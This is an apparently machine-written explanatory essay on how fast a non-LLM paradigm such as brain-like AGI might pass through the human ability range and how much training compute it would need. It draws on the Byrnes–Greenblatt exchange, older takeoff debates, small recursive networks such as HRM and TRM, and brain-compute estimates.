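# How fast non-LLM AI would pass through the human range, and how much compute it would need

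## The question, the two main positions and the units they use

In AI research, takeoff is the period in which AI goes from being modestly useful to being superintelligent, meaning that it works things out much better and faster than people in essentially all fields. Most forecasts of how long takeoff will last extrapolate from the progress of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude. Some researchers doubt that LLMs will reach superintelligence. They expect it to come from another paradigm, a family of AI methods with a different core way of learning, in which case the record of LLMs may be a poor guide. In June 2025, two researchers disagreed publicly about how such a takeoff would go: Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would work like the brain, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

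Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects artificial superintelligence (ASI) to come from "brain-like AGI" and does not expect LLMs ever to reach it. Brain-like AGI is general AI that uses the human brain's kind of learning and planning algorithms, whether researchers copy them from neuroscience or reinvent them. Until shortly before ASI, this work would look like a niche field with a few benchmark results and some enthusiasts. He estimates that getting from that stage to ASI would take zero to two years, with zero possible because a single training run might reach both in the same week. The remaining research would take perhaps 0–30 person-years (a person-year is one researcher's work for a year), and training would need something like one consumer gaming graphics card. In 2025 he tentatively guessed that all this would begin in 5 to 25 years.

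Greenblatt replied in the comments on the essay. He expects any new paradigm to appear first in a weak form, using massive compute and perhaps combined with LLMs, and then to take a reasonable time to cross the range of human ability. He thinks someone will train a system that automates large parts of AI research, using a much bigger cluster, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. His estimate for takeoff is about six months to a few years, with some chance of a decade. He gives about a 3% chance to the extreme case, in which a small team with fewer than 32 top-end chips goes from unimpressive results to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any better-funded group gets there.

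The two ranges overlap, and a takeoff of eighteen months would fit either. Byrnes and Greenblatt differ more sharply on what the world would look like before takeoff. In Byrnes's account there would be almost nothing to see, and a government would learn little from tracking every large data centre, whereas in Greenblatt's, costly and inferior versions of the new method would already be doing valuable work in those data centres.

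### How an LLM learns, and what else learning can mean

Developers train an LLM in two stages. In the first, the network receives a stretch of human text and assigns a probability to each possible next word. The training program then adjusts the network's billions of internal numbers so that the word that actually follows would have received a slightly higher probability. It repeats this over trillions of words. This is imitation learning, because the network learns to reproduce what people wrote.

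In the second stage, called reinforcement learning, the network produces whole answers and is graded on them. People may say which of two replies they prefer, or a program may check whether a sum is right or code passes its tests. Training then strengthens whatever led to the high grades. This requires only a score, not an example answer to copy. It is something like a cook baking twenty cakes and keeping the changes that tasted better, instead of imitating a recipe line by line.

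AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess and Go without human games, starting with random moves and playing against itself. Byrnes considers it the better analogy for brain-like AGI because he thinks the power of LLMs comes almost entirely from imitation. He points to the children who created Nicaraguan Sign Language with no grammatical language around them, and says an LLM trained on data without grammar would never produce grammar. He argues that imitation gives a system human knowledge early but limits it to roughly what people already know, and that a system that learns from scratch has neither this head start nor this limit. Greenblatt replies that developers can add imitation to practically any paradigm, and would do so because it brings earlier results.

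Byrnes also expects brain-like AGI to keep learning as it works, as people do. Someone who takes the controls of an unfamiliar remote-operated robot improves rapidly within a few hours, and no engineer has to redesign anything. An LLM's internal numbers, by contrast, normally stay fixed after release. The model can use whatever text is in front of it, but the next conversation starts from the same network. Continual learning would make an AGI's abilities hard to determine by testing, since it might fail a task on the day of the test and work it out a week later.

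### The units

Training compute is the number of FLOP, or single arithmetic operations such as adding two numbers, used to train a model. Hardware speed is the number of FLOP per second. Nvidia's H200, a modern data-centre chip, performs about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, according to the discussion of *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train. One H200 at full speed would need more than 600 years to do that, so LLM developers build data centres that run many chips at once.

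Such numbers are easier to compare in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. A car in town at 50 kilometres an hour is one OOM faster than a pedestrian at 5, and a propeller airliner at 500 is one OOM faster than the car.

Better methods also get more out of the same hardware. Effective compute puts both gains into one number:

effective compute = physical compute × gain from better algorithms

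The gain is the factor by which a developer would have had to scale up the older method to reach the same performance. Similarly, doubling a car's fuel efficiency extends its range as much as doubling the size of its tank. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Greenblatt estimated that AI progress in mid-2025 was equivalent to around a fifteenfold increase in effective compute per year, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude (OOMs).

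The unit works well within one family of methods but badly when the family changes. If no amount of hardware would bring the old method up to the level of the new one, the gain is infinite and useless for forecasting. Byrnes goes further and regards today's curves of performance against compute as irrelevant to a new paradigm. Two existing types of language network, the older LSTM and the transformer used in current LLMs, already follow different curves. Greenblatt's figures come largely from LLMs, so how far they apply to a new paradigm is part of the dispute.

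The scale for ability is the standard deviation (SD), which measures spread around an average. Men's heights in many countries have an SD of roughly 7 centimetres, so a man 14 centimetres taller than average is 2 SD above it and taller than about 98% of men. Greenblatt measures professional skill the same way, assuming that it also follows a bell curve. In a profession of two million people, the median person ranks 1,000,000th. One SD above that is about rank 300,000, two SD rank 50,000, three SD rank 2,700 and four SD rank 63, while five SD is just beyond the best person in the field. Each additional SD overtakes a larger share of the people still ahead, about 95% of them between two and three SD and about 98% between three and four.

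The human range is the span from an ordinary practitioner to the best person alive. In the marathon, it runs from roughly four hours for a club runner to about two for the best. In the profession of two million people that Greenblatt considers, it is about 5 standard deviations (SD) wide. An AI may cross the range unevenly. Redwood Research notes that a system that only matches top experts across a whole profession may already be far beyond any human at some of the profession's subtasks.

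A key milestone along the way is the automation of AI research and development (R&D), the point at which removing nearly all the human researchers would barely slow AI progress. In Greenblatt's definition, progress slows by less than 5% when everyone but five or ten people is removed, after a short time for adjustment. He leaves a few people in place because some trivial task that nobody had bothered to automate might otherwise hold everything up and distort the measure.

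There is no agreed way to measure takeoff speed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose definitions AI Impacts reproduces, called a takeoff fast if it lasted minutes to days, moderate if it lasted months or years, and slow if it lasted decades or centuries. Tom Davidson measured the time AI would need to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100%. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* gives his estimate as about three years, with significantly superhuman systems within a year after that. Byrnes's two years would be a moderate takeoff on Bostrom's scale, though most people in the current debate would call it very fast.

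### The older argument

The disagreement is much older than the current systems. Dai and Crowley's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* records that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, debated the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008, and again live in June 2011. Hanson expected a gradual transition, like the spread of farming or industry. Yudkowsky, borrowing a phrase, described a "brain in a box in a basement" scenario, in which a small team finds some deep new insights, combines them with published ones, and builds an AI clever enough to reprogram itself, after which its intelligence explodes. According to the *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*, he guessed that about ten major insights were still missing, and he pictured the first working prototype running on a two-gigahertz processor, an ordinary computer chip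 of the time. Byrnes places himself much nearer to this scenario than most safety researchers do, but he does not think the leap requires the AI to improve itself.

The best-known case for gradual change is *Takeoff speeds* (2018), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. He argued that a slightly worse version of any given AI will come first, because it is easier to build, and that it would already transform the world almost as much. He also gave a testable definition of a "slow" takeoff, in which world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even that would be extremely fast by any historical standard, since world output now doubles roughly every 25 years.

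In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through Christiano's essay point by point and then debated it with him. In the transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky accepts that forerunners always exist but denies that their effects are proportionate. He points out that an almost critical nuclear pile existed an hour before the first critical one, but it produced almost no power. The Wright brothers built prototypes, but none that flew at a fifth of the speed. Chimpanzees have perhaps 95% of the human brain's machinery but far less than 10% of the human impact on the world. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for science or technology, whereas companies will select AI for usefulness at every step and so leave no large gain unused. Yudkowsky thought this missed the point, because if a small change to an ape's brain opened up so many fields at once, then designs with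 that property exist, and AI researchers may find one.

Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* finds Christiano persuasive in arguing that the chimpanzee case deserves little weight, but also observes that both men kept using whichever comparison suited them. Christiano disagreed with Yudkowsky less than the framing suggests, since he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

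Neither position depends on LLMs. Christiano made his argument in 2018, when LLMs were a minor research topic, and the 2021 exchange mentions GPT-3 only in passing, alongside aeroplanes and nuclear piles. Greenblatt can therefore apply the whole 2018 argument to a paradigm that nobody has yet invented. Yudkowsky's objection applies equally well to such a paradigm, and comparisons with other technologies will not settle which position is right.

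### What the answer depends on

The 2025 exchange is easier to analyze because it depends on four quantities that one can at least try to estimate: the compute needed for training, the inefficiency of early versions, the ability gained from each tenfold increase in compute, and the research that remains after the first useful version.

The amount of compute needed for training determines who can build the system. If a graphics card is enough, Byrnes thinks tens of thousands of groups around the world will be able to build it. Only a handful of companies can try if it takes as much compute as the largest LLMs.

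Early versions of a method may need more compute than later ones, and their inefficiency determines how large a computer is needed to make the method work for the first time. This need not delay progress, because the data centres built for LLMs would be a hardware overhang, meaning existing compute that its owners could immediately switch to a new method. Once all of that compute is in use, further progress has to wait for new chips or better algorithms.

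The compute a system needs to cross the human range then depends on how much ability it gains from each tenfold increase in compute. Suppose the range is 5 SD wide. If each tenfold increase added 1 SD, the system would need 100,000 times as much compute to cross it. If each added 5 SD, it would need only ten times as much, which a company with spare machines might manage in one training run.

But extra chips don't help if progress requires a new idea. Thirty person-years of remaining research would take a team of a hundred less than four months. If the true figure is thousands of times larger, the new paradigm would be visible, expensive and only partly useful for years, unless the AI could take over the research.

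## Which alternatives to language models exist, and what they cost to train

One way to estimate how much compute a new paradigm would need is to look at how much the alternatives to LLMs have used so far. Researchers are pursuing at least six. Two are being developed by start-ups with more than a billion dollars each, one has produced networks that train on a handful of chips, and two have no working systems yet.

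### The candidates in late 2026

Byrnes's own candidate is a learning algorithm modelled on the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. He believes more or less the whole cortex runs one general algorithm, which starts from random connections and keeps learning from what a person sees, hears and does. But he thinks nobody has discovered this algorithm yet, so there are no results or training runs to report. He bases his figure of one gaming card on theoretical estimates of how much computing the brain does.

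Whole-brain emulation would not require understanding the brain's algorithm. Engineers would scan a particular brain in fine detail and simulate it, and the copy would start with everything the original had learned. It would keep learning only if the simulation also reproduced how connections between neurons change. Researchers have mapped the wiring of a fruit fly's brain, but not of a whole mouse brain. The money would go to scanning and simulation, and there would be hardly any training in the usual sense.

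Predictive world models are much further along. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, wants a system that learns how the world works mainly by watching it. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, explains that his design compresses what it sees into a short summary and predicts the next summary rather than every pixel. Similarly, someone who sees a cup slide off a table expects it to hit the floor but doesn't picture each splinter. A robot running Meta's V-JEPA 2, a version of this design, moved objects it had never seen before on command. LeCun's full plan adds a second part that acts, observes the consequences and learns from them, so the system would keep learning in use.

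Yann LeCun's world-model start-up, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion. The head of Odyssey, another world-model company, told the publication Transformer that today's general-purpose world models are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". GPT-2, an LLM from 2019, had less than a hundredth as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) as its successor, GPT-3. To improve as much as LLMs did after GPT-2, world models would need far more data. The best data would be first-person video of ordinary chores. Little of it exists, so some start-ups pay people to cook and do laundry while wearing head-mounted cameras.

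David Silver led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind until 2026 and worked on AlphaZero. His company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised over $1 billion in April 2026 to build systems that learn by trial and error, without imitating human data. It has no product yet. AlphaZero is still the best-known result of this approach, though it had the advantage of playing games with fixed rules and a clear winner.

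Outside games, AI systems that learn from experience have so far needed a huge amount of it. Transformer compares a Florida teenager, who needs 50 hours of supervised driving to get a licence, with Waymo's self-driving cars, which have covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. At an average of 30 miles an hour, the real miles alone took over six million hours. The comparison leaves out the sixteen years the teenager has already spent learning how objects and people move. Even so, a method that needed only a thousandth of Waymo's experience would be a big advance, and an algorithm like the brain's is supposed to offer an advance of that kind.

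Program synthesis starts from a few worked examples, searches for a short computer program that turns every example input into its output, and then runs that program on a new input. The best-known advocate of program synthesis is François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzle tests and co-founded ARC Prize, the organisation that runs them. In its review of the 2025 competition, ARC Prize (2025) lists a system called SOAR that solved up to 52% of the first ARC-AGI test. SOAR improves with use because its developers retrain it on its own search attempts. But an LLM writes the candidate programs, so SOAR depends on the paradigm it might replace, and its full training cost includes that of the LLM.

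None of these candidates is anywhere near the human range on general tasks, and only LLMs come close to it across many kinds of work. AlphaZero is far above the human range in board games, and Waymo's software can drive, but neither could do the other's task or write a report.

If the next paradigm comes from LeCun or Silver, it will come from a well-known company that can afford large computers. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, says that AI is returning to an age of research, "just with big computers". That is closer to Greenblatt's picture than to Byrnes's scenario of a niche field with a few enthusiasts. Byrnes could reply that the famous programmes might not be the ones that succeed. The sixth candidate, very small recursive networks, has looked much more like what he describes.

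### Two very small networks

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, June 2025) describes HRM, a network with 27 million parameters that learned to solve hard puzzles from about 1,000 examples of each kind. DeepSeek R1, an LLM released the same year, has 671 billion parameters. HRM had no earlier training on text, and its developers at Sapient Intelligence said they had modelled it on the brain.

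The result that attracted the most attention was on ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows two or three pairs of coloured grids. The same unstated rule, such as "fill in every enclosed shape", turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, with two attempts allowed. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, has the same format but is harder.

HRM contains two small networks that run at different speeds. The fast one works on the details for several steps, then the slow one updates the overall plan, and the fast one starts again from the new plan. After a few cycles, the model produces an answer. During training, a program compares this answer with the correct one and adjusts the parameters. The model then tries again from its latest internal state, up to 16 times per puzzle. The developers credited much of the performance to the two speeds, which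 they compared with slow and fast rhythms in the brain.

ARC Prize tested this explanation in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* by removing or replacing one part at a time. A plain transformer of the same size, with no tuning, scored within about 5 percentage points of the brain-inspired two-speed network, so that design contributed little. The part that helped most was a loop that gives the model repeated passes at a problem, which the original paper had barely discussed. One extra pass raised the score by 13 points, and eight passes doubled it. The benefit came mainly during training, since a model trained with 16 passes scored over 15 points higher even when it had only one pass at the test.

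A few months later, *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which drops HRM's biological inspiration. TRM is a single two-layer network with 7 million parameters that alternates between updating a kind of scratchpad and revising a draft answer. It is simpler than HRM and a quarter of the size, and it scored higher on every puzzle set both were tested on.

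| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM, developers' result (2025) | 27 million | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| HRM, ARC Prize's hidden tasks (2025) | 27 million | 32% | 2% |
| TRM (2025) | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek R1, an LLM (2025) | 671 billion | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| Grok 4, an LLM (2025) | 1.7 trillion | 66.7% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, an LLM (2026) | not public | 97.5% | 90.4% |
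| GPT-6 Astra, an LLM (2026) | not public | 98.5% | 95.0% |

Training TRM for the ARC tests took about three days on four Nvidia H100 chips, or roughly 290 chip-hours. An H100 is about as fast at arithmetic as an H200, so the total was at most about 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, a twenty-thousandth of what GPT-4 took. CompressARC is even smaller, with 76,000 parameters, and solves about 20% of ARC-AGI-1. According to ARC Prize, it starts each puzzle with random parameters, uses no other data, and runs for about 20 minutes on an RTX 4070. That is a consumer gaming card, the kind of hardware Byrnes has in mind.

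But HRM's answers were not cheap, even though its training was. ARC Prize spent $201 testing HRM on 120 ARC-AGI-2 tasks, or $1.68 a task, and HRM solved 2% of them. At the end of 2025, the LLM Claude Opus 4.5 solved 37.6% at $2.20 a task. HRM's cost was that high because it includes training. The LLM's price covers only its use, since its developer had already paid for training and could spread that cost over all its customers.

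HRM needs new training for new puzzles because it identifies each puzzle by a label that it must learn in training. It trains on the puzzle's worked examples with the label attached, and at the test it receives only the label and the new grid, not the examples. This is not cheating, because the training data doesn't include the test answers.

TRM has the same limitation. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) tested a trained copy that solved 40% of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks. When they replaced each label with a blank or random one, it solved none. They also found that more than a quarter of the original score came from voting, in which TRM attempts 1,000 rotated, shifted or recoloured versions of each puzzle and submits the most common answer. With a single attempt per puzzle, it scored 29.25%.

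Most of HRM's ability on the ARC test came from training on the test puzzles' own worked examples. When ARC Prize left out the 560 training puzzles that were not part of the test and trained HRM only on the worked examples of the 400 test puzzles, its score fell from 41% to 31%. Its learning can be narrow in Sudoku too. *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that an HRM trained on ordinary 9×9 grids fully solved 64% of 9×9 puzzles but no 4×4 puzzles, which most people who know the rules would find trivial.

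Making these networks bigger did not help, which may be the most important finding for the question of takeoff. When Jolicoeur-Martineau doubled the number of layers in TRM and halved the number of loops to keep the computation about equal, accuracy on hard Sudokus fell from 87.4% to 79.5%. She suspects that a larger network memorises the few examples available instead of learning the rule. The best design also differed from puzzle to puzzle. Replacing one component raised the Sudoku score by almost 13 points but lowered the score on mazes from 85% to zero. A company that wanted to turn TRM into a general system would therefore need more than extra computing power.

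Later work has improved these networks much more on some puzzles than on others. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) describes a related method that reaches 99.9% on the hard Sudokus. The paper's own simplified version of TRM gained 5.4 points on ARC-AGI-1 but only half a point on ARC-AGI-2, where it scores about 8%.

LLMs improved much faster over the same period. In October 2025, Jolicoeur-Martineau reported that TRM beat Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on both ARC tests, although Grok 4 was already well ahead of TRM. By September 2026, five LLMs had scored at least 89% on ARC-AGI-2, according to the table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Some of this progress may come from familiarity with the puzzles. ARC Prize found that Gemini 3 used the correct ARC colour codes even though its instructions never mentioned them, which suggests that its training data contained many ARC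 puzzles.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is a better check because its games are unfamiliar and come with no instructions. ARC Prize had predicted that it would require new ideas. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scores 62.7% when it has to rely on its own notes and 99.9% with OpenAI's memory features switched on. With those features, it used fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize does not consider Astra to be AGI, since the games are small and have fixed rules and goals. The runs cost $26,000 and $19,000. People received about $13 for each game they attempted, and ARC Prize estimates that a brain would use less than a tenth of a cent of electricity per game. So LLMs can now do these tasks, but the brain still uses far less energy to do them.

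HRM and TRM show that some tasks on which large networks perform well don't require a large network, so an LLM's size doesn't show that any particular skill needs that much compute. But doing one task cheaply doesn't show that general intelligence would be cheap. A pocket calculator costs a few dollars and beats most people at arithmetic. GPT-4 cost more to train than HRM or TRM, but it learned law, programming, translation and thousands of other things as well as puzzles. To be strong evidence for Byrnes's claim about a gaming card, HRM or TRM would have to learn many unrelated skills without a new design for each. Their failure to do so isn't strong evidence against him either, because neither uses the algorithm he expects researchers to find.

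They do illustrate a practical problem with his scenario, in which the decisive line of research looks like a niche field until shortly before ASI. HRM looked like such a line of research in the summer of 2025, and it took months of careful testing to show how limited it was. Governments watching for the decisive research would see many such false alarms.

### How new the next idea has to be

Even if none of today's alternatives to LLMs succeeds, a later one that does may be a close relative of LLMs. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander argues against the view that AGI must be far away because it needs a new paradigm. He asks how new that paradigm would have to be, and treats the history of AI as a family tree. Neural networks date from the 1950s, networks with several layers from 1967, modern deep learning from about 2010, and the transformer from 2017.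 Chatbots and step-by-step reasoning came later. An AGI that is not an LLM would still have branched off somewhere on this tree.

Alexander thinks the branch is probably recent. AGI will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one. It will probably also use deep learning, which seems a reasonable way to imitate the brain's learning on a computer. LeCun, for example, rejects LLMs but not deep learning. If the branch is recent, the missing idea would be about as big as the transformer or, at most, deep learning.

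To estimate how long such an idea might take, he uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted for a certain time will probably last about as long again. In its usual form, if *a* years have passed since the last breakthrough of a given size, then

chance of waiting more than *t* further years = *a* / (*a* + *t*)

The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the formula gives a 50% chance that the next idea of that size arrives within nine years and a 25% chance that it arrives within three. Deep learning was sixteen years old, so the formula gives a 50% chance of another idea of its size within sixteen years and a 25% chance within about five. Alexander regards these waiting times as upper bounds because there are far more AI researchers now than in 2010 or 2017, and AI will increasingly help them.

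The weak point of Alexander's argument is the choice of branch. If AGI needs an idea as fundamental as the multi-layer network of 1967, the same formula gives 59 years for an even chance and about 20 for a 25% chance. A rule of thumb applied to a single date also can't give a precise estimate. More than one idea may be missing, and finding two in succession would take longer. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in an interview that Transformer quotes that there is a roughly 50% chance that "one or two big ideas" are still needed. Alexander's argument does refute the claim that a new paradigm must be decades away, and Byrnes, who guessed 5 to 25 years in 2025, would not disagree.

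Alexander expects that if LLMs stop improving, AI companies will spend a few months trying out the proposals they already have, and progress will then continue from where it stopped at the same rate. He reasons that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, and the large computers now exist. Byrnes would reject this conclusion, which assumes that the new method starts at the level where LLMs ended. An algorithm that learns from scratch might start far below that level and then improve much faster. A shared ancestor would make it easier to reuse existing chips and software, which could shorten the early stages, but we can't infer from it how fast the algorithm would improve afterwards.

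### Why rival architectures end in a tie

Several groups have tried to replace the transformer, which compares each word with all the earlier words in a text and so needs a lot of computation when the text is long. Three alternative designs, RWKV, Mamba and xLSTM, instead keep a running summary of fixed size and update it with each new word, so they need less computation for long texts. In overall ability, they roughly match transformers but do not clearly beat them.

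One commenter on Byrnes's essay took the tie as evidence against him. If such different designs all reach the same level, the commenter argued, something they share must set the limit, and the obvious candidate is the amount of compute and data. A network copied from the cortex would then reach about the same level too, and would need as much compute as the others to go further. Another commenter replied that the limit might come from the whole approach, since RWKV, Mamba and xLSTM learn by imitating human text, just as transformers do. A tie among them is therefore little evidence of how a system that learns in another way would perform.

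Both commenters have a point, and the first is probably right about designs within the LLM family. The old LSTM improved less with additional compute than the transformer did, but xLSTM, its modernised version, has largely caught up, so a design's advantage seems to fade once engineers improve the alternatives. A newly announced improvement to LLM architecture will probably bring a modest gain.

But Byrnes proposes a different way of learning, not a better network design, and the tie cannot test his proposal because all the competitors learn in the same way. The HRM experiments slightly support his view. Replacing the network's design changed the score by about 5 points, while changing how it trained doubled the score, though only on one kind of puzzle. AlphaZero is a stronger example. It used a fairly ordinary neural network and surpassed human play because it learned from its own games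 instead of human ones. This was possible because the rules of chess and Go determine who has won, so the program could score millions of its own games. No comparable result exists yet for work such as running a company or choosing a research question, where success is much harder to score.

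## How much compute it would take to train a brain-like system

The human brain is the only known example of the kind of learning Byrnes has in mind, so estimates of the compute for brain-like AGI usually start there. They treat growing up as a training run. A newborn's brain takes in experience for about twenty years, and at the end its owner can do an engineer's job. The compute for that run is a simple product:

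lifetime compute = operations per second × seconds from birth to adulthood

Twenty years is about 6.3 × 10<sup>8</sup> seconds. Some estimates use 32 years, or 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, which changes the result by less than a factor of two. The number of operations per second is far less certain, because the brain doesn't do arithmetic and researchers have to estimate how many additions and multiplications would do the same job as one second of its activity.

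### How much arithmetic would replace a brain

The usual starting point is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020). Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote it for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. His main method counts signals. A neuron signals by firing a short electrical pulse, or spike, which reaches other neurons across junctions called synapses. Carlsmith's summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), gives a range for each factor:

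10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second × 1 to 100 FLOP per spike = 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second

The last factor is the arithmetic for calculating how an arriving spike affects the next neuron. Simple models need about one operation, and Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case the real effect is more complicated. Counting neurons instead of synapses gives the same range, since there are about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons and calculating whether one fires might take between 100 and a million operations per second. He thinks the slower chemical signals would add little. The changes during learning probably fit within the range too, but he is less sure of this, and the uncertainty matters here because a system in training is learning all the time.

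He then checked the range against parts of the brain whose work computers can already imitate. One is the retina, the tissue in the eye that first processes an image. The roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated that a computer could do the retina's job with 10<sup>9</sup> calculations per second, if that job were only to detect edges and motion. But the retina also anticipates movement and adapts to changes in light, and neural networks that predict its output more accurately need roughly 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second. The whole brain is between a thousand and a million times bigger than the retina, depending on whether one compares weight, neurons, synapses or energy use. Moravec's figure therefore gives 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> for the brain, and the neural networks give 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup>. The retina is a weak check because these two ranges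 don't overlap.

An estimate based on the visual cortex gives a narrower range, from about 10<sup>13</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>17</sup>. An efficient image-recognition network uses about 10<sup>9</sup> FLOP per picture, and a person can recognise about ten pictures a second. To scale this up, Carlsmith had to guess what share of the visual cortex recognises images and how much better it does so than the network. He calls these guesses "very made-up".

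Physics sets a looser limit. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and on that power an ideal conventional computer could perform at most about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP per second. The brain could in theory get around this limit by erasing fewer bits than a computer does, but several of the experts were confident that it falls far below the limit anyway.

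Carlsmith concludes that it is more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second is enough to do what the brain does, given the right software, and puts the chance that it takes more than 10<sup>21</sup> at less than 10%. He warns in the full report that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low numbers.

### Twenty years of operations

Multiplying by twenty years gives the lifetime estimate. The prices below scale from Greenblatt's 2025 estimate that 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP costs roughly $200,000.

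| Brain's operations per second | FLOP in 20 years | Compared with GPT-4's training | Time on one H100 at full speed | Price in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>13</sup> | 6.3 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 1/3,200 | 73 days | $4,200 |
| 10<sup>14</sup> | 6.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 1/320 | 2 years | $42,000 |
| 10<sup>15</sup> | 6.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 1/32 | 20 years | $420,000 |
| 10<sup>16</sup> | 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1/3 | 200 years | $4.2 million |
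| 10<sup>17</sup> | 6.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 3 times as much | 2,000 years | $42 million |

A graduate student could pay for a training run at the bottom of the range. A run at the top would cost more than GPT-4's, but well-funded companies could still afford it.

Greenblatt's own rough estimate for a human lifetime is 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, which corresponds to a brain doing about 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second for twenty years. A single chip running at 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second, roughly the speed of a gaming card, would take 95 years to do that much computation. But the compute would cost $200,000, a small sum for a start-up, and Greenblatt expected the price to fall to about $30,000 within five years. His case for large data centres therefore depends on early versions being inefficient, not on the compute in a human lifetime.

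### Cotra's anchors

Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, used his work in a 2020 draft report forecasting the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She asked how much compute it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods. She compared the training run with six biological quantities, which she called anchors, and weighted each one. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on the report, describes the anchors as "intuitively compelling guesses".

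The lifetime anchor is the amount of computation a brain performs from birth to age 32. The research organisation Epoch AI puts this at about 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, and reports that Cotra raised it to a median of 10<sup>28</sup>, or 500 times the training compute of GPT-4. But 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second for 32 years is only 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a thousandth of the starting figure. Epoch AI's account doesn't explain the difference.

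At the other extreme, the evolution anchor counts all the computing that nervous systems have done since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that about 10<sup>21</sup> ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one had the brain of a nematode, a tiny worm. At a few thousand operations per second per animal over at least half a billion years, the total is about 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP, which is more than any conceivable data centre could do.

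Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5% and the evolution anchor 10%. She put most of her weight on estimates between 10<sup>32</sup> and 10<sup>37</sup> FLOP, which assume that a network about as powerful as the brain would need as much training data as trends in existing neural networks suggest. She doubted the lifetime anchor because machines are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts, and because it implied a substantial chance that the compute used for AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing program, was already enough for transformative AI.

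The second reason has little force against Byrnes. If the right algorithm was missing, AlphaStar's failure to transform the world shows only that compute isn't enough without that algorithm. More generally, Cotra estimated the compute needed with 2020 methods, and Byrnes expects a method that nobody had in 2020. Her higher figures are still a useful warning about how much compute a brain-sized network would take if it needed as much data as today's networks do.

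### Byrnes's estimate

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes gives a 75% chance that a single gaming computer from January 2023 with an Nvidia RTX 4090 card could run an AGI that does science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. The card performs about 8.3 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP per second. He assumes that researchers have known how to build such an AGI for about three years and have had time to make it efficient. On the prediction site Metaculus, the median forecast was 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second for a similar question about a less demanding kind of AGI.

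Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's count and mostly takes the low end. He uses 10<sup>14</sup> synapses rather than 10<sup>15</sup> because he traces the higher number to an unexplained figure in a talk and some generous rounding. He thinks the average spike rate is closer to 0.1 per second than to 1. One operation per spike seems enough to him because, on one plausible account, the receiving neuron only combines its inputs with simple logical steps. The result is between 10<sup>13</sup> and 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second.

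Byrnes considers even this estimate too high, because it is the compute needed to imitate neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator that is multiplying them, which takes thousands of times more work. The same is true of imitating old video game consoles. The Super Nintendo ran at about 3 megahertz. One programmer's perfectly faithful imitation of it needed a 3-gigahertz PC, but rougher imitations played the same games on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. Byrnes would therefore cut the brain estimate by a factor of perhaps 100, though he says he has no justification for that number. He treats 10<sup>14</sup> as a very conservative upper bound.

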